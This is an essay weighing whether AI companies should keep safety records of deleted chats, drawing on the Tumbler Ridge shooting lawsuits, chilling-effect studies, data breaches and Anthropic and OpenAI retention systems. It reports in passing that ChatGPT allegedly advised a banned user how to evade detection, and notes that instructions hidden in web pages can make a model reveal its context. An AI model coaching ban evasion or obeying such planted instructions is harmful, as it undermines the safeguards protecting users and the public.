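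These are allegations, and lawsuits are a poor guide to how often flags work, because when a company spots a danger and someone prevents the harm, there is usually no lawsuit and little to report. Mother Jones' *Victims Allege OpenAI Is Responsible for Mass Shooting* (2026) reports that threat assessors have described cases involving chatbots in which intervention stopped the violence. These cases are evidence that warnings can lead to action in time, but not that a chatbot company's stored records provided the warnings.

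Someone also has to read the retained history. According to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside the OpenAI Team Reading the Darkest Chats Too Late To Help*, OpenAI has very few people to review millions of ChatGPT messages, and they are falling behind on the disturbing ones. If a company keeps more records without hiring more reviewers, users lose privacy and may gain very little protection.

Old chats could have helped at Tumbler Ridge in one way. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI had begun refining its referral criteria with outside experts several months before her letter. The new criteria apparently weren't ready before February. If they had been, OpenAI could have applied them to accounts it had already banned for violence, and the company says it would then have referred this one. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, said OpenAI had told his government that the police would have heard about the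 account if the changes had been in place before the killings.

Even so, a company that keeps the chats that led to its most serious bans can correct an old decision when its standards improve. A reviewer would need to read what the person wrote, so an identifier and a one-line reason wouldn't be enough. This is a good argument for keeping some chats, but only those of the small group of users whom reviewers have banned for violence.

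### Would a smaller record be enough?

The fourth premise depends on what the company needs the record for. Recognising a banned user can require only a hashed device identifier, as in the Finnish case.

That kind of record might have exposed the shooter's second account, which Futurism reported was in her real name. Many people share names, but a match with someone banned for violence could at least prompt a reviewer to look. A phone number or device identifier would be more precise. None of this would have required OpenAI to keep the June chats.

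Keeping an identifier doesn't help if the company ignores it. The lawsuits quote customer service advice in which OpenAI allegedly told people with deactivated accounts that they could register again immediately with another email address, and explained how to create an alias of the old address that its system would treat as new. OpenAI declined to comment on specific allegations. If the quotation is accurate and applied to people banned for violence, the company was telling them how to avoid a basic check for returning users.

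The shooter could have evaded a block on one service by borrowing a phone or switching to another chatbot. A source in Canadian law enforcement told Mother Jones that the ban looked like an attempt to limit OpenAI's corporate risk and leave the person to use an alternative. The Tumbler Ridge shooting is better evidence for keeping ban identifiers than for keeping conversations, but it doesn't show that keeping either would have saved the victims.

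A company may not need history to catch some returning users. Follman reports that the shooter told ChatGPT about her ban. If she did, a system that sent such admissions to a reviewer could have exposed her second account from a single chat. OpenAI declined to tell Follman whether it had ever flagged that account.

A pattern within one account is harder to detect with so little data. If Marta threatens the man upstairs in ten chats and deletes each one, the company can't tell from her email address that she is getting angrier. Instead of all ten chats, it could keep a note such as "ten threats against the same neighbour since March", which would preserve most of the pattern and leave out her health, her work and everything else she mentioned. However, neither Marta nor a reviewer could check the note once the chats were gone. The company could reduce this problem by keeping only the sentences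 that contain the threats, which is still far less intrusive than keeping everything.

### Records that protect the user

A record can also protect the person who wants to delete it. Suppose Marta tells ChatGPT one night that she doesn't want to go on living, and deletes the chat in the morning. Ten days later she asks about the dose of her sleeping pills. Most people who ask this want to take them safely, so a plain answer would normally be best. If ChatGPT still had a note about that night, it could ask how she was, answer more carefully and tell her where to find help. OpenAI's simulated tests suggest that such notes make answers safer.

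Companies have only recently begun to look for this kind of danger. According to the Khaleej Times' *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, when disturbing conversations with ChatGPT were already spreading, OpenAI's investigators were looking for problems such as fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of self-harm or distress.

This argument avoids some weaknesses of the four premises. It doesn't depend on Marta hiding anything, since she may delete the chat out of embarrassment. It also doesn't require anyone to decide whether to call the police. In August 2025, OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to law enforcement, out of respect for users' privacy. The assistant itself can use the note when it is relevant.

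The main objection is paternalism, which means overriding someone's choice for their own good. Marta is an adult, the crisis was hers, and she decided she didn't want the assistant to know about it. If she confides in a friend and later asks them never to mention it, the friend will probably remember but can use judgment about when to worry. A note in a database may make ChatGPT cautious every time she asks about medicine, long after she has recovered. She may find that humiliating and may get worse answers to ordinary questions.

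Defenders of the note can reply that a choice made during a crisis isn't always settled. Someone who deletes a chat at four in the morning may be ashamed, exhausted or still in danger, and may be glad a week later that the assistant remained careful. Keeping the note for a few weeks would override her wishes only briefly, and she would usually just get a question or a helpline number she didn't need. People accept a similar delay when a bank holds a suspicious payment for a day.

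The reply works well for the first days or weeks, but it is much weaker if Marta is calm two months later and asks the company again to delete the note. By then the company has no particular reason to think she can't judge for herself, and "you might relapse" would justify keeping the note forever. The objection has less force if the user is a child. A parent or doctor might reasonably keep a 14-year-old's disclosure in mind even if the child asked them to forget it.

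Asking users in advance would avoid most of the conflict. When she is well, Marta could choose whether ChatGPT should remember a future crisis for a month, even if she deletes the chat during that time. The company would then be following a decision she made instead of its own view of what is good for her. Some people at risk would decline, and the feature wouldn't protect them. Marta could also change her mind during the month, and in the EU she would be entitled to withdraw her consent, so the record of her crisis might still be deleted when it would be most useful.

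Sometimes someone other than the user deletes the history. A violent man who has his partner's phone could delete the chats in which she described what he did to her. She would have good reason to want a copy kept, but this doesn't require exempting the chats from her control. The company could keep deleted chats for a limited time and let her restore them after checking her identity, and she could still choose to erase them permanently.

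## The argument against an exemption

Keeping a safety record can be wrong even if the record prevents harm. Critics can object that an exemption takes control away from users, discourages them from confiding, lets an old mistake count against them, or creates a store of data that someone will misuse. Some of these objections apply to any exemption, while others apply only to one that is broad, secret or permanent.

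### Loss of control

If a company keeps a note of a user's suicidal crisis after she deletes the chat, it has misled her into thinking it erased the information she most wanted gone. Other data left behind after a deletion, such as an outdated summary, might concern recipes or holidays, but a safety exemption would mostly cover threats, abuse and despair.

Whether the delete button deceives people depends on what they believe it does. Kaleva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy and Safety Experiences and Concerns of U.S. Women Using Generative AI*, interviewed 18 Americans who had asked chatbots about sexual and reproductive health. Fifteen thought the company would probably keep copies of anything they deleted. Some participants in *Understanding Users' Privacy Perceptions Towards LLM's RAG-based Memory* (2025) believed that an assistant's memory ends with the chat window. A misleading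 button would deceive people who believe this, but not those who already expect the company to keep copies.

Regulators can treat a misleading delete function as unlawful. In 2023 the US Federal Trade Commission alleged that Amazon had kept transcripts of children's conversations with its Alexa assistant after parents deleted the recordings. Amazon paid $25 million to settle but denied breaking the law.

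Clear notice could prevent the deception. When Marta presses delete, the company could tell her, "This removes the chat. We will keep a record of your ban until March 2028." A sentence on a help page would be much less effective, since she has no reason to look for it at that moment.

Notifying her wouldn't give her back any control, though, and users seem to care about control separately. Tran, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, asked 300 American ChatGPT users to each rate the acceptability of 30 invented cases in which someone shared their chats. The cases varied in who received the chats, why, and under what conditions. Informed consent, anonymous data and the removal of identifying details made the sharing more acceptable. The recipient and the purpose had no detectable effect, even though the purposes ranged from fighting terrorism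 to personalising adverts.

An exempt safety record usually has none of the three features that reassured people. The company keeps it without consent and links it to a person. Calling the purpose "safety" may therefore do little to make the record acceptable. However, the hypothetical cases involved sharing chats with outsiders, and people may mind less if a company keeps the records to itself.

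Defenders of an exemption can reply that nobody has complete control over records of how they treated others. A driver can't delete a speeding conviction. A ban is also the company's own decision, so letting Marta erase it would give her control over the company's record of its own actions.

This is a good reply for bans, but it doesn't work for a note about her suicidal thoughts, because she confided them and wronged no one. The objection therefore rules out all secret exemptions and is a strong argument against keeping crisis notes without the user's consent. It doesn't rule out a ban record that the company tells her about.

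### Will people stop confiding in chatbots?

A chilling effect occurs when people avoid something lawful because they fear what will happen if someone is watching. If Marta knows that the company will keep a note whenever she mentions suicide, she may say nothing. The assistant then can't help her at the time, and it has no note to use in helping her later.

In a survey of 3,800 people aged 11 to 25 in four European countries, 51% found it easy to discuss mental health and personal problems with a chatbot, compared with 37% for a psychologist (Insurance Journal, 2026). Some people hide suicidal thoughts because they fear that whoever they tell will call the police, who will take them to a psychiatric hospital against their will (Speaking of Suicide, 2025). If confiding in a chatbot seemed to carry the same risk, people might no longer find it easier than talking to a psychologist.

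The best-known evidence of chilling comes from June 2013, when documents leaked by Edward Snowden revealed PRISM, a US government programme for collecting data from companies such as Google and Microsoft. In *Government Surveillance and Internet Search Behavior*, Marthews and Tucker (2015) studied how often people in the United States and ten of its trading partners searched Google for 282 terms that year. The terms came from a government monitoring list, a list of embarrassing subjects and Google's most popular searches. Almost 6,000 online workers each rated how likely one term was to get someone into trouble.

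Searches for terms that seemed likely to cause trouble with the US government fell by about 10% after the leaks. These were the main terms affected in the United States, while in the other countries searches for personally sensitive terms fell too. Google publishes only relative search volumes, so the researchers couldn't count how many searches people avoided. The statistics blog StatsChat, in *Who's afraid of the NSA?* (2014), called the American change "small but definite" and criticised a report that Americans had stopped searching for forbidden words.

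*Chilling Effects* (Penney, 2016) found a larger drop on Wikipedia. The study tracked monthly views of 48 English articles on subjects linked to terrorism, such as dirty bombs, from January 2012 to August 2014. Average monthly views fell 19% after the leaks, from about 2.78 million to 2.25 million.

A simple average can confuse a sudden drop with a slow decline that had already begun, so Penney also fitted this model:

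Yₜ = β₀ + β₁t + β₂Dₜ + β₃Pₜ

Here Yₜ is the number of views in month t, Dₜ changes from 0 to 1 when the leaks appear, and Pₜ counts the months since then. The coefficient β₂ measures the sudden drop and β₃ the change in the monthly trend. With all 48 articles included, the immediate drop was almost 30% of the previous month's views, and the trend didn't change significantly.

The article on Hamas distorted these results because its views surged during the Gaza conflicts of November 2012 and July 2014. With that article excluded, the immediate drop was just under 20%, and the trend went from a rise of about 30,000 views a month to a fall of about 33,000. There is evidence of a sudden drop with or without the article, but the evidence of a lasting one depends on excluding it.

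A true control group was impossible because the leaks were news everywhere. The Boston Marathon bombing in April 2013 may also have raised interest in terrorism just before the leaks, which would exaggerate the fall that followed. Penney asked 415 people how likely they would be to avoid each subject if they knew the government was monitoring them. The average answer was 2.62 on a scale from 1 to 5, slightly below the midpoint. Together, the two studies make a chilling effect likely, though probably moderate.

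They also concern a government that can prosecute people. A company's note that makes an assistant more careful is much less frightening, at least if the note stays with the company.

Interviews with chatbot users suggest that their willingness to disclose depends heavily on the consequences they fear. Fifteen of the 18 people in Kaleva and colleagues' study withheld something, such as their name or details of their health. One wanted to ask about miscarriage but didn't. Six of the nine who lived in states that ban abortion said legal risk was the main reason they avoided asking chatbots about abortion. Only two of those nine had asked or would ask, compared with five of the nine in states where abortion is legal. Yet 15 of the 18 felt comfortable or neutral about discussing sexual and reproductive health in general.

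A participant in *I had nobody to turn to* (2026), a study of LGBTQ+ people, worried that a chatbot might be connected to a government trying to track transgender people. Others valued chatbots as a private place to talk before they had come out. The same person could easily feel both ways, and would have the most to lose if a record were kept after they deleted it.

Many people keep confiding in chatbots despite their doubts. Most participants in *Exploring User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Concerns* (2025) were unsure what happened to the mental health information they gave chatbots, but none wanted to stop using them. In a poll by KFF, an American health policy organisation, 41% of people who used AI for health information had uploaded personal medical information such as test results. Pew Research Center (2026) found that only 29% of people who use chatbots for health said they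 would be extremely or very comfortable sharing such information. These figures cover only chatbot users, so they leave out people who avoid chatbots because of privacy fears.

*The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (Cox, Jacobsen and van Berkel, 2025) reports the experiment closest to the question about memory. In it, 127 people talked to a chatbot on two days, once about loneliness and once about hobbies. The chatbot introduced itself to half of them as a stranger that wouldn't remember the conversation, and to the rest as a companion that would.

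When people discussed loneliness first, they felt more comfortable with the forgetful chatbot, rating their comfort at about 5.9 out of 7, compared with 5.2 for the other. When they had discussed hobbies the day before, the difference disappeared. People didn't report being any more honest with the forgetful chatbot, and their answers weren't significantly longer. The researchers logged every conversation anyway, to fix technical problems and count words, so people felt more comfortable because of a promise that wasn't quite true.

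None of these studies measures the effect of safety retention itself. In a direct test, researchers would tell some users that a company keeps a note of any crisis even after they delete their history, tell others that it doesn't, and compare what the two groups disclose. Until someone runs that test, we can only guess how much retention discourages disclosure.

Keeping notes could be worthwhile even if it deterred some people from disclosing, provided the notes helped enough. Suppose keeping a note makes each disclosure more useful by a fraction g, but a fraction c of people stop disclosing. If everyone benefits equally from disclosing, the notes do more good than harm only when (1 − c)(1 + g) is greater than 1, or c is below g / (1 + g). If notes made each disclosure 25% more useful, the net benefit would vanish once one person in five stopped disclosing. The people who stop may also be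 those in most danger, which would lower the limit.

A company can't safely avoid the chilling effect by keeping its crisis notes secret. Marthews and Tucker measured what happened when people learned about surveillance that had been going on for years. Secret notes might discourage nobody until a journalist wrote about them, and then discourage many people at once. Telling users about the notes could put some off from the start, but the company could also promise that a note expires within weeks and never goes to the police.

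The chilling effect on what users say is a strong objection to a broad exemption for anything that mentions distress, sex, drugs or violence. It is a weak objection to keeping records of confirmed threats, since those records are partly meant to discourage threats. If Marta chooses in advance to let an assistant remember a crisis for a month, her own choice is also unlikely to scare her out of talking about it.

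### Old records and changed people

Marta may never again want to kick in anyone's door, but a record of the night she wanted to will look the same in ten years. The internet policy scholar Viktor Mayer-Schönberger made the best-known argument for forgetting in his 2009 book *Delete*. He argued that for most of history, people forgot by default and remembering took effort. Cheap storage reversed this, and keeping information now takes less effort than deciding what to delete.

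One of the book's examples is Andrew Feldmar, a Canadian psychotherapist who tried to enter the United States in 2006. A border guard looked him up online and found an article in which Feldmar mentioned taking LSD in the 1960s. The authorities refused to let him in. The article was accurate, but it described something he had done some forty years earlier. Mayer-Schönberger proposed that people set an expiry date whenever they store information.

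The law professor Jeffrey Rosen warned in 2012 that a European right to be forgotten would threaten free speech, because it could force websites to remove true statements. This is a serious worry about newspapers and search engines, but it hardly applies to a risk flag, which the company doesn't publish.

Meg Leta Ambrose argued in 2013 that digital information is less permanent than people assume, since websites close and links break. But a database that a company maintains for seven years doesn't decay in the same way.

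A more relevant reply is that people can learn to make allowances for old information. Mayer-Schönberger considered this and doubted that they would. A sensible reviewer might well ignore a ten-year-old joke, but software that adds up flags will give an old flag full weight unless its designers program it to discount old flags.

Forgetting can benefit society as well as the person concerned. In 2002, Jean-François Blanchette and Deborah Johnson pointed to American rules on bankruptcy, juvenile crime and credit reports, all of which limit how long the past can count against someone. People who can start again have more reason to work, borrow responsibly and obey the law. Likewise, a banned user who knows the ban will end has a reason to behave better, whereas someone banned for life has only a reason to evade the ban.

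The law on spent convictions shows that a legal system can limit the effects of a record without erasing it. Under the UK's Rehabilitation of Offenders Act 1974, most convictions become "spent" after a set period, and people usually don't have to mention them when an employer or insurer asks. In England and Wales, a prison sentence of up to one year becomes spent one year after it ends, and a sentence of more than one year and up to four becomes spent four years after it ends. Life sentences never become spent, and people applying for certain jobs, such as work with children, may have to disclose even spent convictions.

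The police keep their records even after a conviction is spent. In 2009 the Court of Appeal let five police forces keep records of old convictions, including one from 1984 for stealing a packet of meat worth 99p. The law therefore restricts who can use an old conviction against someone, but leaves the record in place for a few official uses.

AI companies could borrow this distinction. For example, an old flag could stop affecting Marta's chats after a year, even if the company kept a ban identifier. But the case for keeping a flag is weak compared with the case for keeping a conviction on record, because a convicted thief has had a chance to defend himself in court, while Marta may not know that a filter ever scored her message. If the law lets people leave a proven crime behind, a company needs a very good reason to keep a suspicion for longer.

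Few eligible people get their criminal records cleared when they have to apply, which is a good argument for automatic expiry dates. In a 2020 paper, J.J. Prescott and Sonja Starr found that only 6.5% of people in Michigan who were eligible to have a conviction set aside succeeded within five years. Those who did rarely reoffended, and their wages rose by more than 22% within a year compared with their earlier trend. They were probably unusually motivated, and judges had approved them, so the same results might not follow for everyone.

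Anyone who accepts this objection has to reject permanent records of ordinary misconduct, and should be especially reluctant to keep unconfirmed flags for years. The objection doesn't rule out keeping a record for a limited time, since people rarely change overnight. The right period depends on how quickly the risk fades, and it may fade much more slowly after a planned attack than after an angry remark.

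### When safety data is used for something else

A company may keep a record for a good reason and later find a more profitable use for it. In 2022 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Twitter of asking users for phone numbers and email addresses to secure their accounts, and then using them to target adverts. The practice ran from 2013 to 2019 and affected more than 140 million people. Twitter paid $150 million to settle the case. Twitter kept the same kinds of data about the banned man in the Irish case, though nobody found that it had used his details for adverts.

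Even records of people in crisis have had commercial uses. Crisis Text Line is an American charity that counsels people by text message, including many who feel suicidal. In January 2022, Politico reported that the charity had shared data from these conversations with Loris, a company it had set up to sell customer service software. The charity said the data was anonymised, and ended the arrangement within days.

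The police can also reuse information that someone gave for protection. In February 2022, San Francisco's district attorney revealed that the city's police had used DNA from a woman's sexual assault examination to link her to a later property crime. She had given the sample to help the police catch her attacker. The district attorney dropped the case, and California later passed a law against the practice.

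Something similar can happen to a conversation with an AI assistant. *When Is Disclosing Private Conversations with AI to the State Justified?* (Cheon, Joo et al., 2026) describes a woman in Florida who wrote to Claude in September 2026 that she would attack the sheriff's office with a gun. Anthropic detected the messages and told the authorities, who arrested her on a charge of making written threats.

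Reporting her may have been right, since a threat like that could be real. But the purpose of using her messages changed at each step. Claude processed them to answer her, Anthropic's systems scanned them for danger, its staff read them to decide whether to report her, and the authorities could then use them to prosecute her. Cheon and colleagues argue that each step needs its own justification, so a good reason for warning the police isn't automatically a good reason for punishing the writer.

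Users can't easily find out where such a chain might end. Cheon and colleagues had three evaluators read 27 public documents from six large American AI companies. Some contained broad permissions to share data and others contained narrower promises about safety, but no company explained which took precedence. None disclosed the specific facts that would lead it to report someone, or whether it would tell the user afterwards. Courts can also order companies to hand over chats in lawsuits unrelated to safety.

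Theft or staff carelessness can expose stored records regardless of policy. Bryan and Lurye reported in 2025 that when reporters asked the Vancouver school district for records about Gaggle, monitoring software meant to keep students safe, the district accidentally gave them access to almost 3,500 unredacted student documents. The files had no password, so anyone with the links could read what children had written about subjects such as suicide and bullying.

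In October 2025, the chat platform Discord said that hackers had attacked a customer service contractor and might have obtained about 70,000 users' photos of identity documents. Discord had used the photos to review appeals about users' ages. Appeals are meant to protect users from a company's mistakes, but these appeals also put users at risk by requiring them to submit identity documents.

In the worst known example, a hacker stole the clinical notes of about 33,000 patients from Vastaamo, a Finnish psychotherapy provider, and in 2020 demanded money from patients in return for not publishing what they had told their therapists. An AI company's crisis notes would be just as useful to a blackmailer. Ordinary chat logs leak too. Tran and colleagues mention that WotNot, a chatbot provider, exposed more than 340,000 files through an unprotected cloud system in 2024.

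These cases show that reuse and theft happen, but not how often, because people rarely write about safety databases that have had no such problems. Separate storage and limits on access might have stopped Twitter's advertising team from reusing the data. They are less reliable against a skilled hacker, and they don't give a company grounds to refuse a valid court order.

Keeping less data is the more dependable protection. A hacker who steals a hashed device identifier and the date of a ban learns very little, but one who steals Marta's chats learns about her sleep, her neighbour and the night she wanted to die. The risk also grows the longer data is kept. If a database had a 2% chance of a serious breach each year, the chance would be about 4% over two years and 13% over seven. The danger of misuse is therefore a strong argument against keeping conversations for years, but a weak one against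 keeping a short ban record that contains none of the user's words.

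## Who should see the retained history

The harm a stored record can do depends largely on who can open it. Marta has little to fear if only a filter ever processes her remark about the door, but much more if a police officer or her landlord's lawyer reads it. Even if a company has good reason to keep a record, showing it to a particular person could still be wrong.

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum's idea of contextual integrity, from her 2010 book *Privacy in Context*, provides a test. On this view, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting in which someone gave it. Nissenbaum describes a flow by the information's subject, sender, recipient and type, and the terms on which it passes. If Marta's GP tells a sleep specialist in confidence that she lies awake every night, the flow fits the norms of medicine, but telling her landlord would break them. Nissenbaum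 presumes that a flow that breaks existing norms is wrong unless someone shows that it serves the setting's purposes, or wider values such as justice, better than the old one.

The test is hard to apply to AI assistants because there are few settled norms for using them. Some people treat ChatGPT like a search engine and others like a friend or a therapist. Norms also follow practice, so if every company scanned every chat, users would come to expect it. The second step of the test matters because that expectation would not make the scanning right.

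In a survey designed around contextual integrity, Tran and colleagues found that consent and anonymity mattered more to users than the recipient did. The terms on which someone sees a record may therefore matter as much as who sees it.

### The model and the filters

Letting the model use a record in a later chat changes the flow of information least. Marta gave the remark to ChatGPT, and ChatGPT would use it to answer her. But the model responds to whoever is using the account. If her son uses the family account to ask about a door chain, he might get a gentle question about her feud with the neighbour. An attacker can also hide instructions in a web page or email that make a model reveal its context. The model can't reveal a note it hasn't received, so the software should supply a note only when it is relevant and limit it to one dated line.

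A system can take some precautions without any user history. OpenAI's *Keeping users safe in the age of AI* (2025) describes a router that reacts to what the user is writing now and sends sensitive parts of the conversation, such as those with signs of acute distress, to models better suited to them. The case for showing the model an old record therefore depends on dangers that the current chat doesn't reveal.

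Automated classifiers can search for those dangers across far more text than people could read, without the risk that a reviewer will gossip about it. But a classifier's result can still lead to a ban, or to a person opening the chat. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic's Data Retention Policies*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, warns that a promise that employees can't see data is different from a promise that the company's systems can't. Software has to decrypt a chat before scanning it, and whoever controls that software could change what it looks for or reports.

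### Human reviewers

People are better than filters at recognising a joke or a chapter of a novel, so a company shouldn't ban anyone for a threat until a person has read it. But staff may also read things they have no reason to read. In February 2026, the Office of the Information and Privacy Commissioner for BC announced in its *Newsroom* that 36 healthcare workers had snooped on records 71 times after an attack on a Vancouver street festival. Those workers had legitimate access to medical records and used it out of curiosity.

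Anthropic designed its controls for retained business data with this risk in mind. They work in four steps:

1. By default, no employee can read a stored conversation.
2. A person can open one only through a controlled route, for example after an automated system flags it for potential harm.
3. Only a small group of approved reviewers can use that route.
4. The system records every access in a log that the reviewers can't suppress or alter.

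Customers can also choose to hold the encryption keys themselves and to receive their own logs of who opened their data.

Anthropic's help page doesn't explain what makes the log tamper-proof, but one common method is a hash chain. Software gives each entry a short code computed from that entry and the previous code. If a reviewer erased the line showing that he had opened Marta's chat, every later code would no longer match the log. Someone who controlled the whole log could recompute all the codes, so the company would also need to periodically give the latest one to an outsider.

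Even a perfect log records only that someone opened a chat, so somebody has to read the entries and judge whether the reasons were good, as with emergency access in hospitals. Anthropic describes these controls only for organisations that previously had zero data retention, so Marta, who has an ordinary subscription, can't assume they cover her.

According to the DeepLearning.AI article, many businesses declined to use Claude Fable 5 because of this arrangement, and the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests AI models, wouldn't run its verified tests on the model because that would have exposed the foundation's secret questions to Anthropic.

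Anthropic has since relaxed the rule. Bonifacic (2026), in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*, reported on 23 November that business customers could now keep prompts and responses on their own servers. The new system, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, was in public beta by 25 November (Pogorelec, 2026, *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*). Customers can choose any combination of their own storage, their own encryption keys and fully automated review (Help Net Security, *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud*). Eligible customers can use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention until the system reaches them.

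### A signal without the text

OpenAI's Private Safety Processing, which the company previewed in August 2026, goes further by keeping OpenAI staff from seeing the text even after a flag. If a law firm uses an OpenAI model through its own software, the prompts and answers stay on the firm's servers, or on OpenAI's servers encrypted with keys that only the firm holds. Automated systems examine related requests together. If they find a risk, the firm receives the full alert, but OpenAI receives only a category and a severity, which it can use to decide whether to restrict the firm's access. The firm can investigate in its own records and, if it wants to appeal, choose what to show OpenAI.

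Each alert reveals very little. With eight categories and four levels of severity, for example, an alert could take only 32 values, none containing any text the firm had written. The one exception is images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material, which OpenAI keeps so that staff can review and report them.

The same design makes mistakes harder to correct. OpenAI's staff can't tell a real attack from a security exercise unless the customer shows them the text. An innocent customer has good reason to share it, but a guilty one can refuse or show only the harmless parts. OpenAI then has to either act on a label it can't check or do nothing.

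It also gives the customer's managers a bigger role. If Marta types something desperate into the firm's assistant, her employer may receive the full alert. By the standard of contextual integrity, that could be worse than a stranger at OpenAI reading it, because her employer decides whether she gets promoted.

| | Anthropic's June 2026 rule | Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (Anthropic) | Private Safety Processing (OpenAI) |
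|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is | With Anthropic or the cloud provider | Optionally in the customer's own storage | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's keys |
| How long it stays there | 30 days, longer after a flag | 30 days, according to the August plan | No period stated |
| Who can read flagged text | Approved Anthropic reviewers | Nobody at Anthropic, if the customer opts for fully automated review | The customer, and OpenAI only if the customer shares it |
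| Status in early December 2026 | Relaxed for eligible customers | Public beta | Previewed, with no announced rollout |

Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that OpenAI planned a broader rollout and a technical white paper in September. Neither seems to have appeared by early December, although OpenAI may have extended the system to some customers without publicity. Until OpenAI publishes the paper, outsiders can't judge how the software reads encrypted text or what else it might send back.

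Consumers get neither system. Private Safety Processing doesn't cover ordinary ChatGPT plans, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*, so OpenAI's staff can still read the chats Marta has at home when a filter flags them. Scanning on the user's device might be an equivalent for consumers, but whoever controls the device could switch the scan off.

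### The user

Marta has the best claim to see a record about herself, because she knows things about the event that nobody at the company knows. She can explain, for example, that she was quoting a film or that her son was typing.

In the EU, Article 15 of the GDPR gives a user the right to a copy of the personal data a company holds about her, including flags and scores. The company must also tell her why it uses the data, who receives it and how long it plans to keep it. The copy must not harm other people's rights, so the company might black out the name of someone who reported her.

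Article 22 generally bars a company from letting software alone make a decision that has legal effects on a user or affects her in a similarly serious way. There are exceptions for decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on her explicit consent. Where the company relies on the contract or her consent, she can still demand human review, give her side and contest the result. An automated flag that makes an assistant slightly more careful probably isn't serious enough to count. A permanent ban might be, particularly if she needs the assistant for her work.

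The EU's Court of Justice has read these rights broadly. It held that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score, in a separate case decided the same day as the one on SCHUFA's insolvency records. By the same reasoning, an AI company might not escape Article 22 by having a reviewer approve whatever the filter suggests. In 2025, the Court held in a case about Dun & Bradstreet Austria that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of how software used their data to reach a result. The company may not have to reveal the algorithm. If it claims a trade secret, a regulator or court weighs that claim against the person's right.

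These rights are only useful if companies honour them. *Canada finds OpenAI violated national privacy laws* (Gülen, 2026) reports that after Canadian regulators investigated ChatGPT, officials said users lacked adequate access to correct or remove their information.

Companies' best reason for withholding flags is that disclosing them can teach users to evade detection, as reportedly happened when ChatGPT advised the Tumbler Ridge shooter. But the danger depends on what the company discloses. If Marta saw an exact score after every message, she could change one word at a time to learn which wording lowered it. A notice quoting her sentence and stating that a reviewer confirmed it as a threat on 3 March would teach her that threats are against the rules, but little about how to evade detection.

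A company can tell users the category and date of a retained record, the words at issue, the consequence and the expiry date, while keeping the scores and the filter's workings secret. An attacker who sends hundreds of versions of a request learns more from the refusals than from such a notice.

Secrecy is easier to justify while the police are investigating an actual threat, as with banks' suspicious activity reports. But a company that decides on its own to delay telling a user should at least set a date when the delay ends.

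The person asking to see the record may not be Marta. A violent partner who has her phone could look for what she has said about him, so the company should confirm that the request is from Marta before showing anything sensitive.

### Trusted contacts, parents and other companies

A friend can go and sit with Marta, which a company cannot do. OpenAI's Trusted Contact feature also fits contextual integrity well, because the user chooses who receives an alert. But if she names her boyfriend in January, then leaves him in May and is afraid of him, he could learn from an alert in June that she is alone and vulnerable. The company should therefore remind her regularly whom she has chosen. It should tell the contact only that she may need help now, because a friend can call her without seeing last year's flags.

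Parents have a stronger claim to see a young child's history than a teenager's. A ten-year-old can't arrange their own care. But a 15-year-old who has told a chatbot that he is gay may be hiding it from the parent who would receive the record. OpenAI's parental controls, introduced in 2025, address this by warning a parent of serious danger without showing them the child's chats. A parent can act on a warning such as "he may be thinking of hurting himself" without knowing the reason.

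Showing individual records to other companies is much harder to justify. OpenAI's *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, from November 2026, argues that stopping online predators requires many organisations to work together, and the signal-sharing programme Lantern shows how they can. But if OpenAI wrongly told Google that Marta was violent, Google's reviewers wouldn't have the chat, and she would have to correct the same mistake twice, even though she might never have used Gemini.

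Some companies hold the data only because they host it. Anthropic says that when a business uses Claude through Amazon or Google, the retained data stays with the cloud provider. This can improve privacy, but it also adds another company from which a court or a hacker could try to obtain the data.

### The police

The case for telling the police is that only they can go to a stranger's house and stop an attack. But a police visit can be frightening or dangerous, and most people who write something alarming won't act on it. Even with very careful review, about half of the people referred in the earlier violence example would be harmless.

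OpenAI refers users to law enforcement when they pose an imminent and credible risk to other people. It now does this even if the user hasn't stated a target, means and timing. In 2025, it said it wasn't referring cases of self-harm. Cheon and colleagues studied six companies and found that none disclosed the specific facts that would lead it to report someone.

Even a published threshold leaves a lot to judgment. According to *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026), OpenAI decided that the shooter didn't meet its threshold, but the plaintiffs claim that two employees who reviewed her account considered her a credible threat.

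A California court is now considering whether OpenAI had any legal duty to warn the police. Mark Stacey, who lost his wife in the shooting, cites a California case that requires psychotherapists to protect people whom their patients threaten. He argues that ChatGPT played a similar role for the shooter. OpenAI replied in November that neither it nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, and asked the judge to dismiss all 41 lawsuits. It also argued that the First Amendment's protection of free speech covers conversations with chatbots.

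A duty to warn would give companies a reason to act on what they flag, but also to report doubtful cases and keep more records in case someone sued. If the duty applied only to threats a company knew about, it might discourage some companies from looking. Legislators could weigh these effects more easily than a court deciding one set of cases. Philippe Dufresne, Canada's privacy commissioner, said Parliament might take up the question, according to Narcity's *OpenAI failed to respect privacy laws, probe finds*.

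A company can warn the police about a user without giving them the user's whole history. The recent threats, the user's identity and any earlier ban for violence would usually be enough to start with. If investigators want the rest, they can ask a judge for a warrant.

### Courts and regulators

A company decides whether to let a reviewer open a chat. It has much less say when a court or regulator demands the chat, and its reason for keeping it may make little difference.

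After the Tumbler Ridge shooting, British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI about its policies and practices and the shooter's interactions with its applications. The company didn't comply, according to Noovo Info's *OpenAI conteste une décision concernant la tuerie de Tumbler Ridge* (2026). In June the commissioner opened an investigation, and in September issued a production order, which legally requires OpenAI to hand over the information. OpenAI has asked the province's Supreme Court to review the order, a challenge the commissioner's office announced on 27 October.

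The investigation concerns how ChatGPT uses personal data in its answers and whether that use is appropriate, including whether the answers might influence behaviour. A privacy regulator has reason to demand information about someone's private conversations, because without it the regulator has to rely on the company's own account of what it did.

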